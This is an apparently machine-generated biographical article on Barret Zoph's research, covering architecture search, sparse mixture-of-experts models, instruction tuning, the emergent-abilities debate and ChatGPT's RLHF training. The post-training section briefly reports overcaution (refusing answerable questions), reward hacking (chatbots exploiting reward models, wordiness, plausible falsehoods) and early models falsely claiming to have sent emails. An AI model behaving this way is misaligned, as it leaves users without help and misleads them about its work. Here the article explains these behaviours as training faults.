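# Barret Zoph: his research and career at Google Brain, OpenAI, Thinking Machines Lab and Google DeepMind

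## Machine translation and automated network design, 2015 to 2020

Barret Zoph is an American artificial intelligence researcher. He helped found neural architecture search (NAS), in which an algorithm instead of a person chooses the structure of a neural network. He later worked on very large language models at Google. At OpenAI he led post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant such as ChatGPT.

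Zoph joined Google Brain in 2016 and stayed for six years, according to The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google*. He moved to OpenAI in 2022, in September according to Dawson's *USC Alumni Paved Path for ChatGPT* (2023), or in August according to *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. He announced his departure in September 2024 and became co-founder and chief technology officer of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. He returned to OpenAI in January 2026, but by late June he was leaving again, as Axios reported in *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). In August he announced he would join Google DeepMind as vice president of research, according to Reuters' *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google* (2026).

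A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in layers that pass their results forward. Training changes these numbers in small steps to bring the network's outputs closer to the right answers on a set of examples. Because a network can do well on its training examples and badly on new ones, researchers set aside a validation set for comparing versions of the network and a test set for the final score. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses a reward, a number that scores each output, in place of right answers, and makes rewarded choices more likely. A language model is a network that predicts the next word or character of a text.

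### Translation at the University of Southern California

Zoph earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at the University of Southern California (USC) in 2016. Dawson reports that he did research with professors Kevin Knight and David Kempe as an undergraduate. On his homepage, Zoph lists work on statistical machine translation with Knight and Daniel Marcu at USC's Information Sciences Institute.

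Statistical systems of that period translated with rules and phrase patterns extracted from texts available in two languages. Neural translation, a newer method, used one network, the encoder, to turn a sentence into numbers and another, the decoder, to turn those numbers into a sentence in the target language. The newer method worked well for French and English, which have a huge supply of translated text, but poorly for languages such as Urdu that have little.

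In *Transfer Learning for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2016), Zoph, Yuret and colleagues worked around the shortage of training text by starting from a network that could already translate another language pair. They trained a "parent" model to translate French into English, using text with 300 million English words. They then copied its weights into a "child" model and continued training on the small amount of text available in, for example, Uzbek and English. Each Uzbek word began with the numerical representation of a random French word, which training then had to correct. The English words kept the parent's representations, which the researchers froze so that training on the small dataset could not degrade them.

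The table gives the results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how much a machine translation overlaps with a human one. The last column shows the results with two standard improvements, mainly pooling eight models.

| Language (into English) | English words in training text | Statistical system | Neural, no transfer | Neural, with transfer | Transfer plus pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1.0 million | 23.7 | 16.8 | 21.3 | 24.0 |
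| Turkish | 1.4 million | 20.4 | 11.4 | 17.0 | 18.7 |
| Uzbek | 1.8 million | 17.9 | 10.7 | 14.4 | 16.8 |
| Urdu | 0.2 million | 17.9 | 5.2 | 13.8 | 14.5 |

Transfer added 5.6 points on average. It did not overturn the older method, which still won on three of the four languages.

Follow-up experiments tested whether the child model benefited merely from its parent's exposure to a lot of good English, by using parents trained only on English. With an English language model as the parent, the Uzbek score was 12.9, compared with 14.4 for the French parent. With a parent trained to copy English sentences, it fell to 5.3, half the score with no parent at all. Training on translation evidently mattered. The choice of frozen parts mattered too. On Uzbek development data, the child scored 15.0 with the English word representations frozen and 13.7 when everything was free to change. The Uzbek models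 fitted their training text about equally well with or without transfer, but those with transfer did better on text outside the training set. Transfer was therefore reducing overfitting, the tendency of a network to learn the chance details of a small dataset.

Zoph wrote other translation papers with Knight. For "Multi-Source Neural Translation" (2016), they built a network that produces a better translation by using versions of the same text in several languages. Zoph shared first authorship of another 2016 paper, on training language models with large vocabularies, with Ashish Vaswani. A year later Vaswani was first author of "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT.

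### A network that designs networks

Zoph joined Google Brain through its residency, a research training programme, where he began working with Quoc Le. They studied network architecture, which covers how many layers a network has, what each layer computes, and how the layers connect. Experts designed architectures by hand, with much trial and error. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) started from the observation that an architecture can be written as a string of symbols, so a network that produces strings can produce architectures.

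They called this network the controller. For image recognition, it specified a stack of convolutional layers, each of which slides small pattern detectors, called filters, across the image. The search then ran in a loop.

1. The controller outputs a design one choice at a time. For each layer it picks a filter height and a filter width (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels) and a number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64 in the first experiments), and it sets which earlier layers connect to this one. Each choice is a draw from a probability distribution that depends on the choices before it.
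2. A program builds the network that the string describes, the "child network", and trains it from scratch for 50 passes through 45,000 images.
3. The child classifies 5,000 validation images. Its accuracy is the reward.
4. An RL update changes the controller's weights, and the loop begins again.

Ordinary training would not work for the last step. It requires a formula for how the score moves when a weight moves slightly, and no such formula connects the controller's weights to the accuracy of a network that somebody has yet to build and train. Zoph and Le used a policy gradient instead, a method that needs only the probabilities of the choices and the reward that followed:

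$$\nabla_{\theta} J \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}(R_k-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_{\theta}\log p_{kt}$$

Here θ stands for the controller's weights and J for its expected reward. The batch contains m designs, each with T choices. p_kt is the probability that the controller gave to choice t of design k, given the earlier choices in that design, and R_k is the design's reward. The gradient of the log-probability gives the direction to move the weights to make a choice more likely. The difference (R_k − b) determines how far the weights move and whether they move in that direction or the opposite one. The baseline b is a running average of recent rewards.

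If the baseline is 0.90 and a new design reaches 0.93, the bracket is +0.03 and every choice in that design becomes a little more likely. A design that reaches only 0.86 gives −0.04, and its choices become less likely. Without the baseline, both designs would make their own choices more likely, since accuracies are always positive, and only the small difference between two large increases would favour the better design. The baseline leaves the average update over many designs unchanged but makes the updates far less noisy. On images, Zoph and Le also cubed the accuracy before using it, which widens the gap between 0.90 and 0.93 from 0.03 to about 0.075.

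The search was very large for its time. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, the controller tried 12,800 designs, with 800 networks training at once on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). The best design had 39 layers and misclassified 4.47% of the test images. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which reduced the error to 3.65%. DenseNet, a human design, had an error of 3.74%, and a later variant of it reached 3.46%. Zoph and Le did not regard the variant as an exact comparison, because it used a parameter-saving device that they had left out. With the manual change, their network rivaled the best human design but did not clearly beat it.

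The language result was cleaner. On Penn Treebank, a small standard corpus of English text, the controller designed a recurrent cell, the unit that language models of that era applied repeatedly as they processed a sentence. Zoph and Le let the controller evaluate 15,000 of about 6 × 10^16 possible cells. The usual measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words left to the model, so lower is better. The best cell reached 62.4, against the previous record of 66.0. When they put the cell into Google's translation system without tuning anything for it, quality rose by 0.5 BLEU.

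The 2023 survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) credits this paper with starting the modern resurgence of the field.

### Reusable cells and shared weights

Training thousands of networks to find a good design is feasible on tiny photographs but not on ImageNet, the field's main test, which has 1.2 million larger pictures in 1,000 classes. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) therefore narrowed the search. Because successful human designs tend to repeat one motif many times, the team fixed the network's overall plan by hand and let the controller design only the motif, a small "cell" that can be stacked as often as a task requires.

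The controller designed two cells, one that keeps the size of the image grid and one that halves its height and width. Each cell had five blocks. For each block, the controller picked two inputs from the results available so far, an operation for each input from a list of 13 (various convolutions, kinds of pooling, or no change), and a way to combine the outcomes. It made 50 choices across both cells. The search ran for four days on about 500 GPUs and covered 20,000 designs, each trained for only 20 passes through the data. The researchers then trained the top 250 in full to find the best one.

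They named the family of networks NASNet. The largest reached an error of 2.40% on CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, the team stacked more copies of the same cell and trained the weights from scratch, so only the design carried over. This larger network classified 82.7% of images correctly, 1.2 points above the best published human design, and used 28% less computation. SENet, an unpublished human design, had the same accuracy but needed nearly twice as much computation. A NASNet small enough for phones reached 74.0%, against 70.9% for ShuffleNet, a human-designed network that used a similar amount of computation.

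The cell search still required more computing power than most laboratories had. In *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018), Pham, Guan and colleagues, including Zoph and Le, observed that the search wasted computation by fully training each child network, measuring its accuracy and then discarding its weights. Their method, ENAS, reuses the weights. It treats every possible design as a path through one large network, so designs that use the same connection share its weights. Training alternates between updating the shared weights with the controller fixed and updating the controller with the weights fixed. After the search, the researchers train the most promising design from scratch.

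It was not obvious that sharing weights would work, since two designs may perform best with different weights. As one reason to try it, Pham and colleagues cited Zoph's translation paper, in which weights learned for one language pair had proved useful for another. ENAS searched for less than 16 hours on a single GPU, cutting GPU time more than a thousandfold. It found a Penn Treebank cell with a perplexity of 55.8, well below the first search's 62.4. Its image cells had an error of 2.89%, slightly worse than the 2.65% of a comparable NASNet.

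### The critics

Pham and colleagues, who included inventors of NAS, wrote that the amount of computation it required kept it from being widely adopted. The original CIFAR-10 search took two weeks on 800 GPUs according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search*, but 28 days according to Zoph and colleagues, which comes to 22,400 GPU-days. ENAS addresses this problem well through weight sharing, but *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that weight sharing does not guarantee that the search will converge, and that it keeps any single design from showing its best performance.

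It was unclear whether the controller contributed much, since one can also draw designs at random and keep the best. Zoph and Le had compared the two methods on Penn Treebank, and reinforcement learning did better. It did better again in the NASNet work, where its best design was more than one percentage point more accurate than the best random one. But the gap had shrunk since the first paper. Zoph and colleagues called random search "a difficult baseline to beat", because people had constructed the search space so well that even random designs were decent.

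Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, compared random search with ENAS. They drew designs at random and stopped training the weak ones early to save computing for those that looked promising. On CIFAR-10 this gave an error of 2.85%, against 2.89% for ENAS. On Penn Treebank it gave a perplexity of 56.4, against the 56.3 they quote for ENAS (Pham and colleagues' own paper has 55.8). When they combined random search with ENAS's weight sharing, they got a better result on Penn Treebank than any earlier NAS method.

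Pham and colleagues had compared ENAS with random designs and reported that the random ones did much worse. A random cell had a perplexity of 81.2, and random image cells had nearly twice the error of the ENAS ones. The two findings are compatible because Pham's team trained one random design from each space, whereas Li and Talwalkar took the best of many. Li and Talwalkar's test is fairer, since a search has to beat the best of many random designs, and their results give little evidence that ENAS's controller helps.

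Li and Talwalkar's result supports the view that much of the credit belongs to the search space, which people designed. It does not settle the matter for NAS in general, because they did not rerun the 800-GPU search or the NASNet search, where the evidence still favours RL. They also acknowledged that DARTS, a rival method that replaces RL with ordinary gradient training, remained ahead of random search with early stopping.

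Li and Talwalkar also found that none of the 12 papers on new NAS techniques published at leading conferences since 2018, including ENAS, provided everything needed to repeat the search exactly. They could not reproduce the published ENAS result on Penn Treebank with the code first released. The ENAS team later released a new version with reproduced figures, which Li and Talwalkar had not checked. Zoph's view of architecture seems to have shifted by 2021, when he co-wrote "Revisiting ResNets", which attributed most of the progress in image classification to better training and larger scale.

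In June 2026 Axios described companies as racing to automate more of AI research, while placing extraordinary value on the few people who know how to direct such work. Designing an architecture, including choosing its layers and filters, is one part of that research. The 2016 controller chose from options that Zoph and Le had written. Automating research would also mean automating the creation of those options, the choice of experiments and the interpretation of their results.

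### Searching for better training data

The controller loop works for anything that one can write as a string of choices and score with a number, including but not limited to architectures. Zoph's group soon applied it to other parts of machine learning that people tuned by hand. In one search, for rules for updating a network's weights during training, the group found two new rules that sped up training in its experiments.

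The best known of these projects concerned data augmentation, the practice of training a network on altered copies of its images. A slightly tilted car is still a car, and training on tilted copies makes the network more accurate on new photographs. The most useful alterations and their best strengths vary between datasets, so *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) searches for them automatically. Each policy is a set of sub-policies, and each sub-policy contains two image operations, such as rotation or shearing, with a probability and a strength for each. During training, the system applies a randomly chosen sub-policy to each image. As in NAS, the search uses a controller and RL to find the policy that gives the highest validation accuracy.

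AutoAugment raised the record accuracy on ImageNet from 83.1% to 83.5% and cut the lowest error on CIFAR-10 from 2.1% to 1.5%. Policies found on one dataset also helped on others, which partly offset the computation needed to find them. As in earlier searches, that computation was heavy. According to *Population Based Augmentation* (2019), the controller's reward required the full training of thousands of models.

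RandAugment, which Zoph wrote with Cubuk, Le and Jonathon Shlens, removed nearly all of this. It has no controller or learned recipes. For each image it picks a fixed number of operations at random and applies them all at the same strength, which leaves two numbers to tune. On his homepage, Zoph describes it as a great simplification and speed-up that still achieved record ImageNet accuracy. Much as with random search in NAS, once people had assembled a good list of options, a sophisticated way of choosing among them added less than its inventors had first supposed, though in this case the inventors discovered this themselves.

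Two other papers from the period deal with robustness, or whether a network keeps working when its inputs change. AugMix, whose first author was Dan Hendrycks, blends several randomly altered versions of an image into one training example. It improved networks' resistance to distorted images and their uncertainty estimates on several benchmarks. "Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples" (2017) studies adversarial examples, which are images with changes, often too slight for a person to notice, that make a network misclassify them. Zoph and his co-authors argued that such examples arise from the uncertainty inherent in a network's predictions, and they used architecture search to look for designs that are more resistant to them.

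## Large sparse language models at Google, 2020 to 2022

Around 2020, papers that introduced a new image-recognition architecture often also improved the training method, then compared the result with older networks trained the old way. This made it hard to tell how much the architecture had contributed. *Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus et al., 2021), which Zoph co-wrote, measured the two effects separately by adding improvements one at a time to ResNet, a hand-designed architecture from 2015. A 200-layer ResNet with standard training classified 79.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly. Better training raised this to 82.2%, and two small architectural changes, both already common, raised it to 83.4%. Training accounted for almost three quarters of the gain. The largest improvement, 1.5 points, came from weakening a penalty on large weights. RandAugment, which Zoph had helped invent, added 0.4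 points.

The team also compared ResNets with EfficientNet, a popular family of networks whose base design came from an architecture search. With better training and better choices of depth, width and image size, the ResNets matched EfficientNet's accuracy and ran 1.7 to 2.7 times faster on TPUs, Google's AI chips. In one pair with 84.0% accuracy, the ResNet did 1.8 times as much arithmetic but took about a third of the time per training step, because EfficientNet's operations spend longer moving data in and out of memory. The search behind EfficientNet had targeted a fixed amount of arithmetic, which predicts speed poorly.

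These results weaken the case for NAS, Zoph's earlier speciality. The training changes added 3.2 points, well over twice the margin by which his NASNet had beaten the best published human design. Bello and colleagues advised researchers to start with a simple architecture and train it at several sizes, instead of using much of their computing power to find the best starting design. Still, the two architectural changes added 1.2 points, and the team noted that gains from training methods may not carry over to other tasks as well as gains from architecture.

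On his homepage, Zoph writes that his last role at Google Brain was staff research scientist, training large sparse language models. He was also a research lead for MUM, a model for Google Search.

### One expert per token

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of its layers contain a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. In a "dense" model, every token passes through every parameter, so a model with more parameters needs more computation. A mixture of experts replaces some of the feed-forward networks with sets of parallel ones, called experts, and adds a small router that selects which experts process each token. The model can then have far more parameters with about the same computation per token.

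In 2017, Noam Shazeer and others built a mixture of experts for language. They conjectured that the router could learn only by comparing experts, so each token had to go to at least two. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) simplified this design by sending each token to only one expert.

The router multiplies the token's numerical representation x by a matrix of weights, which gives a score h_i(x) for each of the N experts. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

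$$p_i(x)=\frac{e^{h_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{h_j(x)}}$$

For three experts with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The token goes to the first expert, and the layer multiplies that expert's output by 0.67. This multiplication makes the router trainable because the probability changes smoothly with the router's weights, whereas picking the highest score is an all-or-nothing step that gives training no direction in which to adjust them.

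TPUs need to know the size of every calculation in advance, so each expert has a fixed number of places:

$$\text{expert capacity}=\frac{\text{tokens in the batch}}{\text{number of experts}}\times\text{capacity factor}$$

With 1,024 tokens, 8 experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert has room for 1,024 / 8 × 1.25 = 160 tokens. If the router sends 200 tokens to one expert, the 40 that don't fit skip the layer and pass to the next one unchanged. A higher capacity factor leaves fewer tokens unprocessed but wastes memory and computation on unused room.

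Nothing so far stops the router from sending most tokens to a few favourites. Fedus and colleagues therefore added a second term to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces:

$$\text{load-balancing loss}=\alpha N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_iP_i$$

Here f_i is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, P_i is the average probability that the router gives to that expert, and α is 0.01. If 8 experts share the tokens evenly, every f_i and P_i is 1/8 and the loss is 0.01. If one expert gets every token with a probability near 1, the loss is about 0.08. Training cannot adjust the fractions f_i directly because they come from counting tokens, but it can lower the probabilities P_i. The loss pushes these down most strongly for the busiest experts. In the experiments, usually less than 1% of tokens went unprocessed.

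The researchers compared their models with T5, Google's earlier family of dense models. They kept the training text, the hardware (32 TPU cores) and the computation per token the same, but let the number of parameters differ. A Switch model with 64 experts reached the quality of T5-Base in one seventh of the time. It was also 2.5 times as fast as T5-Large, which does 3.5 times as much computation per token. A version that used two experts per token took 68.7 hours to reach a set quality with its best capacity factor, compared with 62.8 hours for Switch.

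The team then built two much larger models.

| Model | Parameters | Experts per sparse layer | Operations per sequence of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL (dense) | 11 billion | none | 6.3 trillion |
| Switch-XXL | 395 billion | 64 | 6.3 trillion |
| Switch-C | 1.6 trillion | 2,048 | 0.9 trillion |

Switch-C reached a given perplexity four times as fast as T5-XXL with the same computing budget. This saved computation but not memory, because the hardware must still hold all 1.6 trillion parameters. Fedus and colleagues shrank sparse models by training a small dense model to imitate them, but dense models at least 95% smaller kept only about 30% of the improvement in quality.

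### Unstable training and overfitting

Switch-XXL did better than Switch-C, the other large model, after the same number of training steps, but its training was sometimes unstable, so the team did not complete the planned run. Both models also did worse than expected after fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task. A partly trained Switch-XXL scored 87.5 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, compared with 89.3 for T5. Switch-C predicted text about as well as Switch-XXL but scored 87.7 on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, compared with 89.6 for Switch-XXL. Switch-C had four times as many parameters but did far less computation per token, which suggests that extra parameters cannot fully replace computation.

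Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022), in *ST-MoE*, took up both problems. To study instability they needed a model that was small enough to train repeatedly but large enough to fail, and they settled on one with 32 experts. Two of its six ordinary runs became unstable. Several known remedies, including adding random noise and limiting the size of each weight update, made all three test runs stable but worsened the model's predictions. The remedy that did not was a new term in the loss, the router z-loss:

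$$L_z=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{x}\Big[\log\big(e^{h_1(x)}+\dots+e^{h_N(x)}\big)\Big]^2$$

The outer sum runs over the B tokens in a batch, and h_1(x) to h_N(x) are the router's scores for token x. The inner sum grows quickly with the scores, so the term penalises large ones. Large scores are a problem because computers round large numbers more coarsely. In bfloat16, a compact format that speeds up training, the rounding error can reach 0.016 for numbers between 2 and 4, and 8 for numbers between 1,024 and 2,048. The softmax then magnifies the error. Suppose ten experts have a score of 128 and an eleventh has 128.5. Rounding lowers the eleventh score to 128, and that expert's probability falls from 0.142 to 0.091. Capping large scores would not help, because it happens after the rounding.

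All three runs with the z-loss were stable, and their predictions were slightly better than the baseline's. But three runs are weak evidence, because if a third of ordinary runs fail, three in a row will succeed by luck about 30% of the time. The team went on to train a model that used over three times as much computation per token as Switch-XXL, which is stronger evidence.

Sparse models had trouble in fine-tuning mostly because they overfit. Zoph and colleagues fine-tuned a sparse and a dense model on two SuperGLUE tasks, one with 250 training examples and one with more than 100,000. The sparse model learned the training examples faster on both tasks. On new examples, it beat the dense model by several points on the large task but did worse on the small one. Sparse models also did best with smaller batches and larger weight updates, almost the reverse of what suited dense models, so researchers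 who reused a dense model's settings could lose the whole benefit of sparse pre-training.

The paper also revised the advice to use a single expert per token. At a larger scale than in the Switch experiments, using two experts per token slightly improved predictions with a negligible loss of speed. The improvement was about a twentieth of that from tripling a dense model's size.

The final model had 269 billion parameters but used as much computation as a dense model with 32 billion. The table compares it with the best earlier fine-tuned models.

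| Benchmark | What it tests | Previous best | ST-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | language understanding | 90.9 | 91.2 |
| ARC Challenge | school science questions | 81.4 | 86.5 |
| XSum | summarising news articles | 24.6 | 27.1 |
| WebQuestions | factual questions, no text supplied | 42.8 | 47.4 |
| SQuAD | questions about a passage | 91.3 | 90.8 |
| CommitmentBank | inference, 250 training examples | 99.2 | 98.0 |

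The last row suggests that overfitting on small tasks remained. The researchers also looked at which tokens went to which experts. In the part of the model that reads the input, some experts handled mostly punctuation, verbs or proper names, but many had no recognisable speciality. The researchers found no meaningful specialisation in the part that writes the output.

### Wider use of sparse models

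*GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021), which Zoph also co-authored, compared a sparse model of 1.2 trillion parameters with GPT-3, OpenAI's dense model of 175 billion. GLaM took 456 megawatt-hours of energy to train, compared with 1,287 for GPT-3, and needed about half as much computation per token. Its average score on 29 tasks was still higher, at 62.7 against 56.9 with no examples in the prompt and 68.1 against 65.2 with several.

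Mixtures of experts later became common among the largest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. According to their developers' technical reports, three prominent models from 2025 use a small fraction of their parameters for each token: 22 billion of 235 billion in Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model, 32 billion of about 1 trillion in Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, and 5 billion of 117 billion in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Qwen3 and Kimi K2 send each token to eight routed experts rather than one, and gpt-oss-120b sends each token to four.

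### Instruction tuning

A pre-trained language model continues text, so it may repeat a question instead of answering it. Instruction tuning aims to make the model follow instructions for new tasks by fine-tuning it on many other tasks written as instructions with good responses. Google's first version, described in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), improved performance on new tasks in models with 68 billion parameters or more but reduced it in models with 8 billion or fewer, perhaps because the training tasks used up the smaller models' capacity.

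Zoph co-authored the larger follow-up, "Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models" (2022), which used a method called Flan. According to Wei and Tay's *Better Language Models Without Massive Compute* (2022), the team fine-tuned PaLM, Google's largest dense language model, on more than 1,800 tasks. Some but not all prompts included worked examples, and part of the data showed step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Performance on unseen tasks rose with both model size and the number of training tasks. Fine-tuning improved the 540-billion-parameter PaLM by 9.4% on average and took only 0.2% of the computation used for pre-training.

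*The Flan Collection* (2023) found that the training data produced better models than earlier public collections did, often by large margins. Instruction tuning is a form of post-training, which Zoph later led at OpenAI.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Pre-training loss falls smoothly and predictably as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), another paper Zoph co-authored, argued that specific skills may not follow this pattern. It called an ability emergent if large models have it and small ones lack it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. GPT-3 models, for instance, scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers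 suspected that the model's design was the cause, but PaLM later succeeded with a similar design at a larger scale.

The claim matters for safety because harmful abilities might appear in the same way. Wei and colleagues listed inadvertent deception and harmful content among the possible risks of future models. They also thought the thresholds could change. Instruction tuning first seemed to need 68 billion parameters, but another team soon made it work with 11 billion.

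Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, objected that the jumps come from how researchers score the models. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model earns a point only if every digit is right. If its chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, its chance of a fully correct answer rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, so steady progress looks like a sudden leap. When the three researchers gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, the leap disappeared. With more test questions, they also found that small models which had seemed unable to do the sums scored above chance. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two measures, both all-or-nothing.

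Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that strict scoring can hide gradual progress, but they considered this an incomplete explanation because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, which have no long answers to get partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing. When they scored another model family, LaMDA, on the probability it gave to each option, its jumps vanished too. Their argument explains the curves well, but it doesn't make the abilities less important in practice, because an arithmetic answer with one wrong digit is still wrong.

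In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) defended a version of the original claim. They trained more than 30 models and plotted test scores against pre-training loss instead of model size. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which covered school mathematics and exam questions, models stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved gradually. The threshold remained on the two exam tests when they used a continuous measure, the probability of the correct answer. This supports the view that early results can fail to reveal a coming ability, but not that the ability arrives all at once.

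Other researchers dispute what the tests measure. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues' conclusion that the supposed abilities come from a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains only some reported cases, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and in models' internal representations during single training runs. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), for example, reports abrupt changes in several such measures at once. This evidence is about one model as it trains, whereas Wei and colleagues' claim was about differences between small and large models.

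## Post-training at OpenAI, 2022 to 2024

Zoph joined OpenAI in August or September 2022, a few months before the company released ChatGPT on 30 November. In his resignation note, reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI leadership shakeup*, he wrote that he joined "right before ChatGPT". Several colleagues also moved from Google Brain to OpenAI, including Liam Fedus, first author of the Switch Transformer paper (McKay, *Liam Fedus to Lead Post-Training at OpenAI as Luke Metz Departs*), and Luke Metz, who left OpenAI in autumn 2024 after two years. The credits of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) also include Irwan Bello, Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who had written papers with Zoph at Google on ResNets, emergent abilities and instruction tuning.

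The group worked on post-training. A pre-trained model can imitate almost any kind of writing on the web. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the creation of ChatGPT, told Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that post-training narrows this range to one persona, an assistant that tries to be helpful. Google's Flan models had learned to follow instructions from fixed example answers. OpenAI added reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage in which the model learned from people's judgements of its own answers.

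### How OpenAI trained ChatGPT

ChatGPT began as a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022. OpenAI then used the same methods as for InstructGPT, an earlier model that follows instructions, but collected the data slightly differently (OpenAI, 2022).

The first step was supervised fine-tuning. Human trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT examples, which it had converted into dialogues, and trained the model to predict the assistant's words.

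OpenAI acknowledged that imitation has a weakness, because the ideal answer depends on what the model has already learned, but trainers write the examples from their own knowledge. If a trainer correctly names an obscure town's mayor, a model that was never trained on that fact may just learn to state names confidently.

The second step used comparisons instead. OpenAI took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives and asked trainers to rank them. It used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that gives a score r(x, y) to a response y in a conversation x. OpenAI published no formulas for ChatGPT, but the InstructGPT paper gives the loss. For a single pair, it is:

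$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here y_w is the response that the trainer preferred and y_l is the other one. σ turns the gap between their scores into a predicted probability that the trainer prefers y_w. Suppose the reward model gives 1.5 to response A and 0.5 to response B. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that the trainer prefers A is 73%. If the trainer prefers A, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap slightly. If the trainer prefers B, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the scores in the opposite direction by a much larger amount. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to both scores changes nothing. A ranking of four responses supplies six such pairs.

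In the third step, the chatbot wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and an RL algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) made high-scoring responses more likely. PPO is a policy-gradient method, like the one that trained Zoph's architecture controller in 2016, with a string of tokens in place of a string of design choices. But the controller's reward was a measurement, the accuracy of a real network on real images. A reward model's score is only a prediction of what a trainer would like, and a chatbot under enough pressure to raise the score will find responses that the reward model wrongly rates highly. The main part of the InstructGPT objective therefore includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

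$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the chatbot in training gives to a response, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the supervised model gave to it, and β is the strength of the penalty. The 𝔼 means an average over conversations and the chatbot's responses to them. If β is 0.1 and a response with a score of 2.0 has become 20 times as likely as it was in the supervised model, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or 0.30, which lowers the score to 1.70. A response with a score of 1.8 and an unchanged probability has no penalty, so it now ranks higher.

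OpenAI went through the process several times. It traced some of ChatGPT's remaining faults to the training. Trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, so the model became wordy. RL had no "source of truth", so false answers that sounded plausible could earn a good score. Training the model to be more cautious made it refuse questions it could answer correctly. These are problems of alignment, the effort to make an AI system behave as its developers and users intend, because in each case the model learned what the training rewarded instead of what OpenAI wanted.

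Some faults were easy to fix. Early versions of the model would say they had sent an email or called a taxi, which they could not do. Schulman recalled that about 30 examples of the model explaining such a limit were enough to fix this, and that the fix also worked for many abilities the examples did not mention. He gave the number from memory, and OpenAI has published no experiment to support it.

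### Zoph's documented part

Zoph helped turn an existing model into ChatGPT by training it with this method, which others had invented. InstructGPT and the GPT-3.5 base model both existed before he arrived, and the GPT-4 report does not list him among the people who did "Foundational RLHF and InstructGPT work".

OpenAI's ChatGPT announcement lists Zoph second in its acknowledgements, after Schulman. His position may reflect alphabetical order rather than rank, since the eleven names after Schulman's, from Barret Zoph to Shengjia Zhao, are ordered by first name. The list places him in what seems to be the core group, but it doesn't give anyone's role.

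The GPT-4 report lists 23 core contributors to "Reinforcement Learning & Alignment", with Schulman as overall lead and Zoph as overall training lead. Zhao led the work on the reward model, Jan Leike and Ryan Lowe led alignment, and Johannes Heidecke and Chong Zhang led refusals and model safety. Zoph also appears in eight longer lists of contributors, including those for datasets, the main training runs, model safety, refusals and the evaluation of ChatGPT, but in none of the lists for pre-training.

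Zoph also worked on later models. OpenAI's *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023), the credits for the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, lists him under deployment, alignment and post-training research. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) credits him under "Additional Leadership" and as an author of the launch post. OpenAI's credits for o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, name Fedus among the leaders of the reasoning research, but not Zoph.

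Zoph was vice president of research for post-training when he left. He wrote in his resignation note that he had built the team "from scratch with John Schulman and others" and had run it. But in May 2024, Patel introduced Schulman as the person who led post-training. The two evidently shared the leadership for some of the period, though the published credits do not show how they divided it.

### What post-training changed in GPT-4

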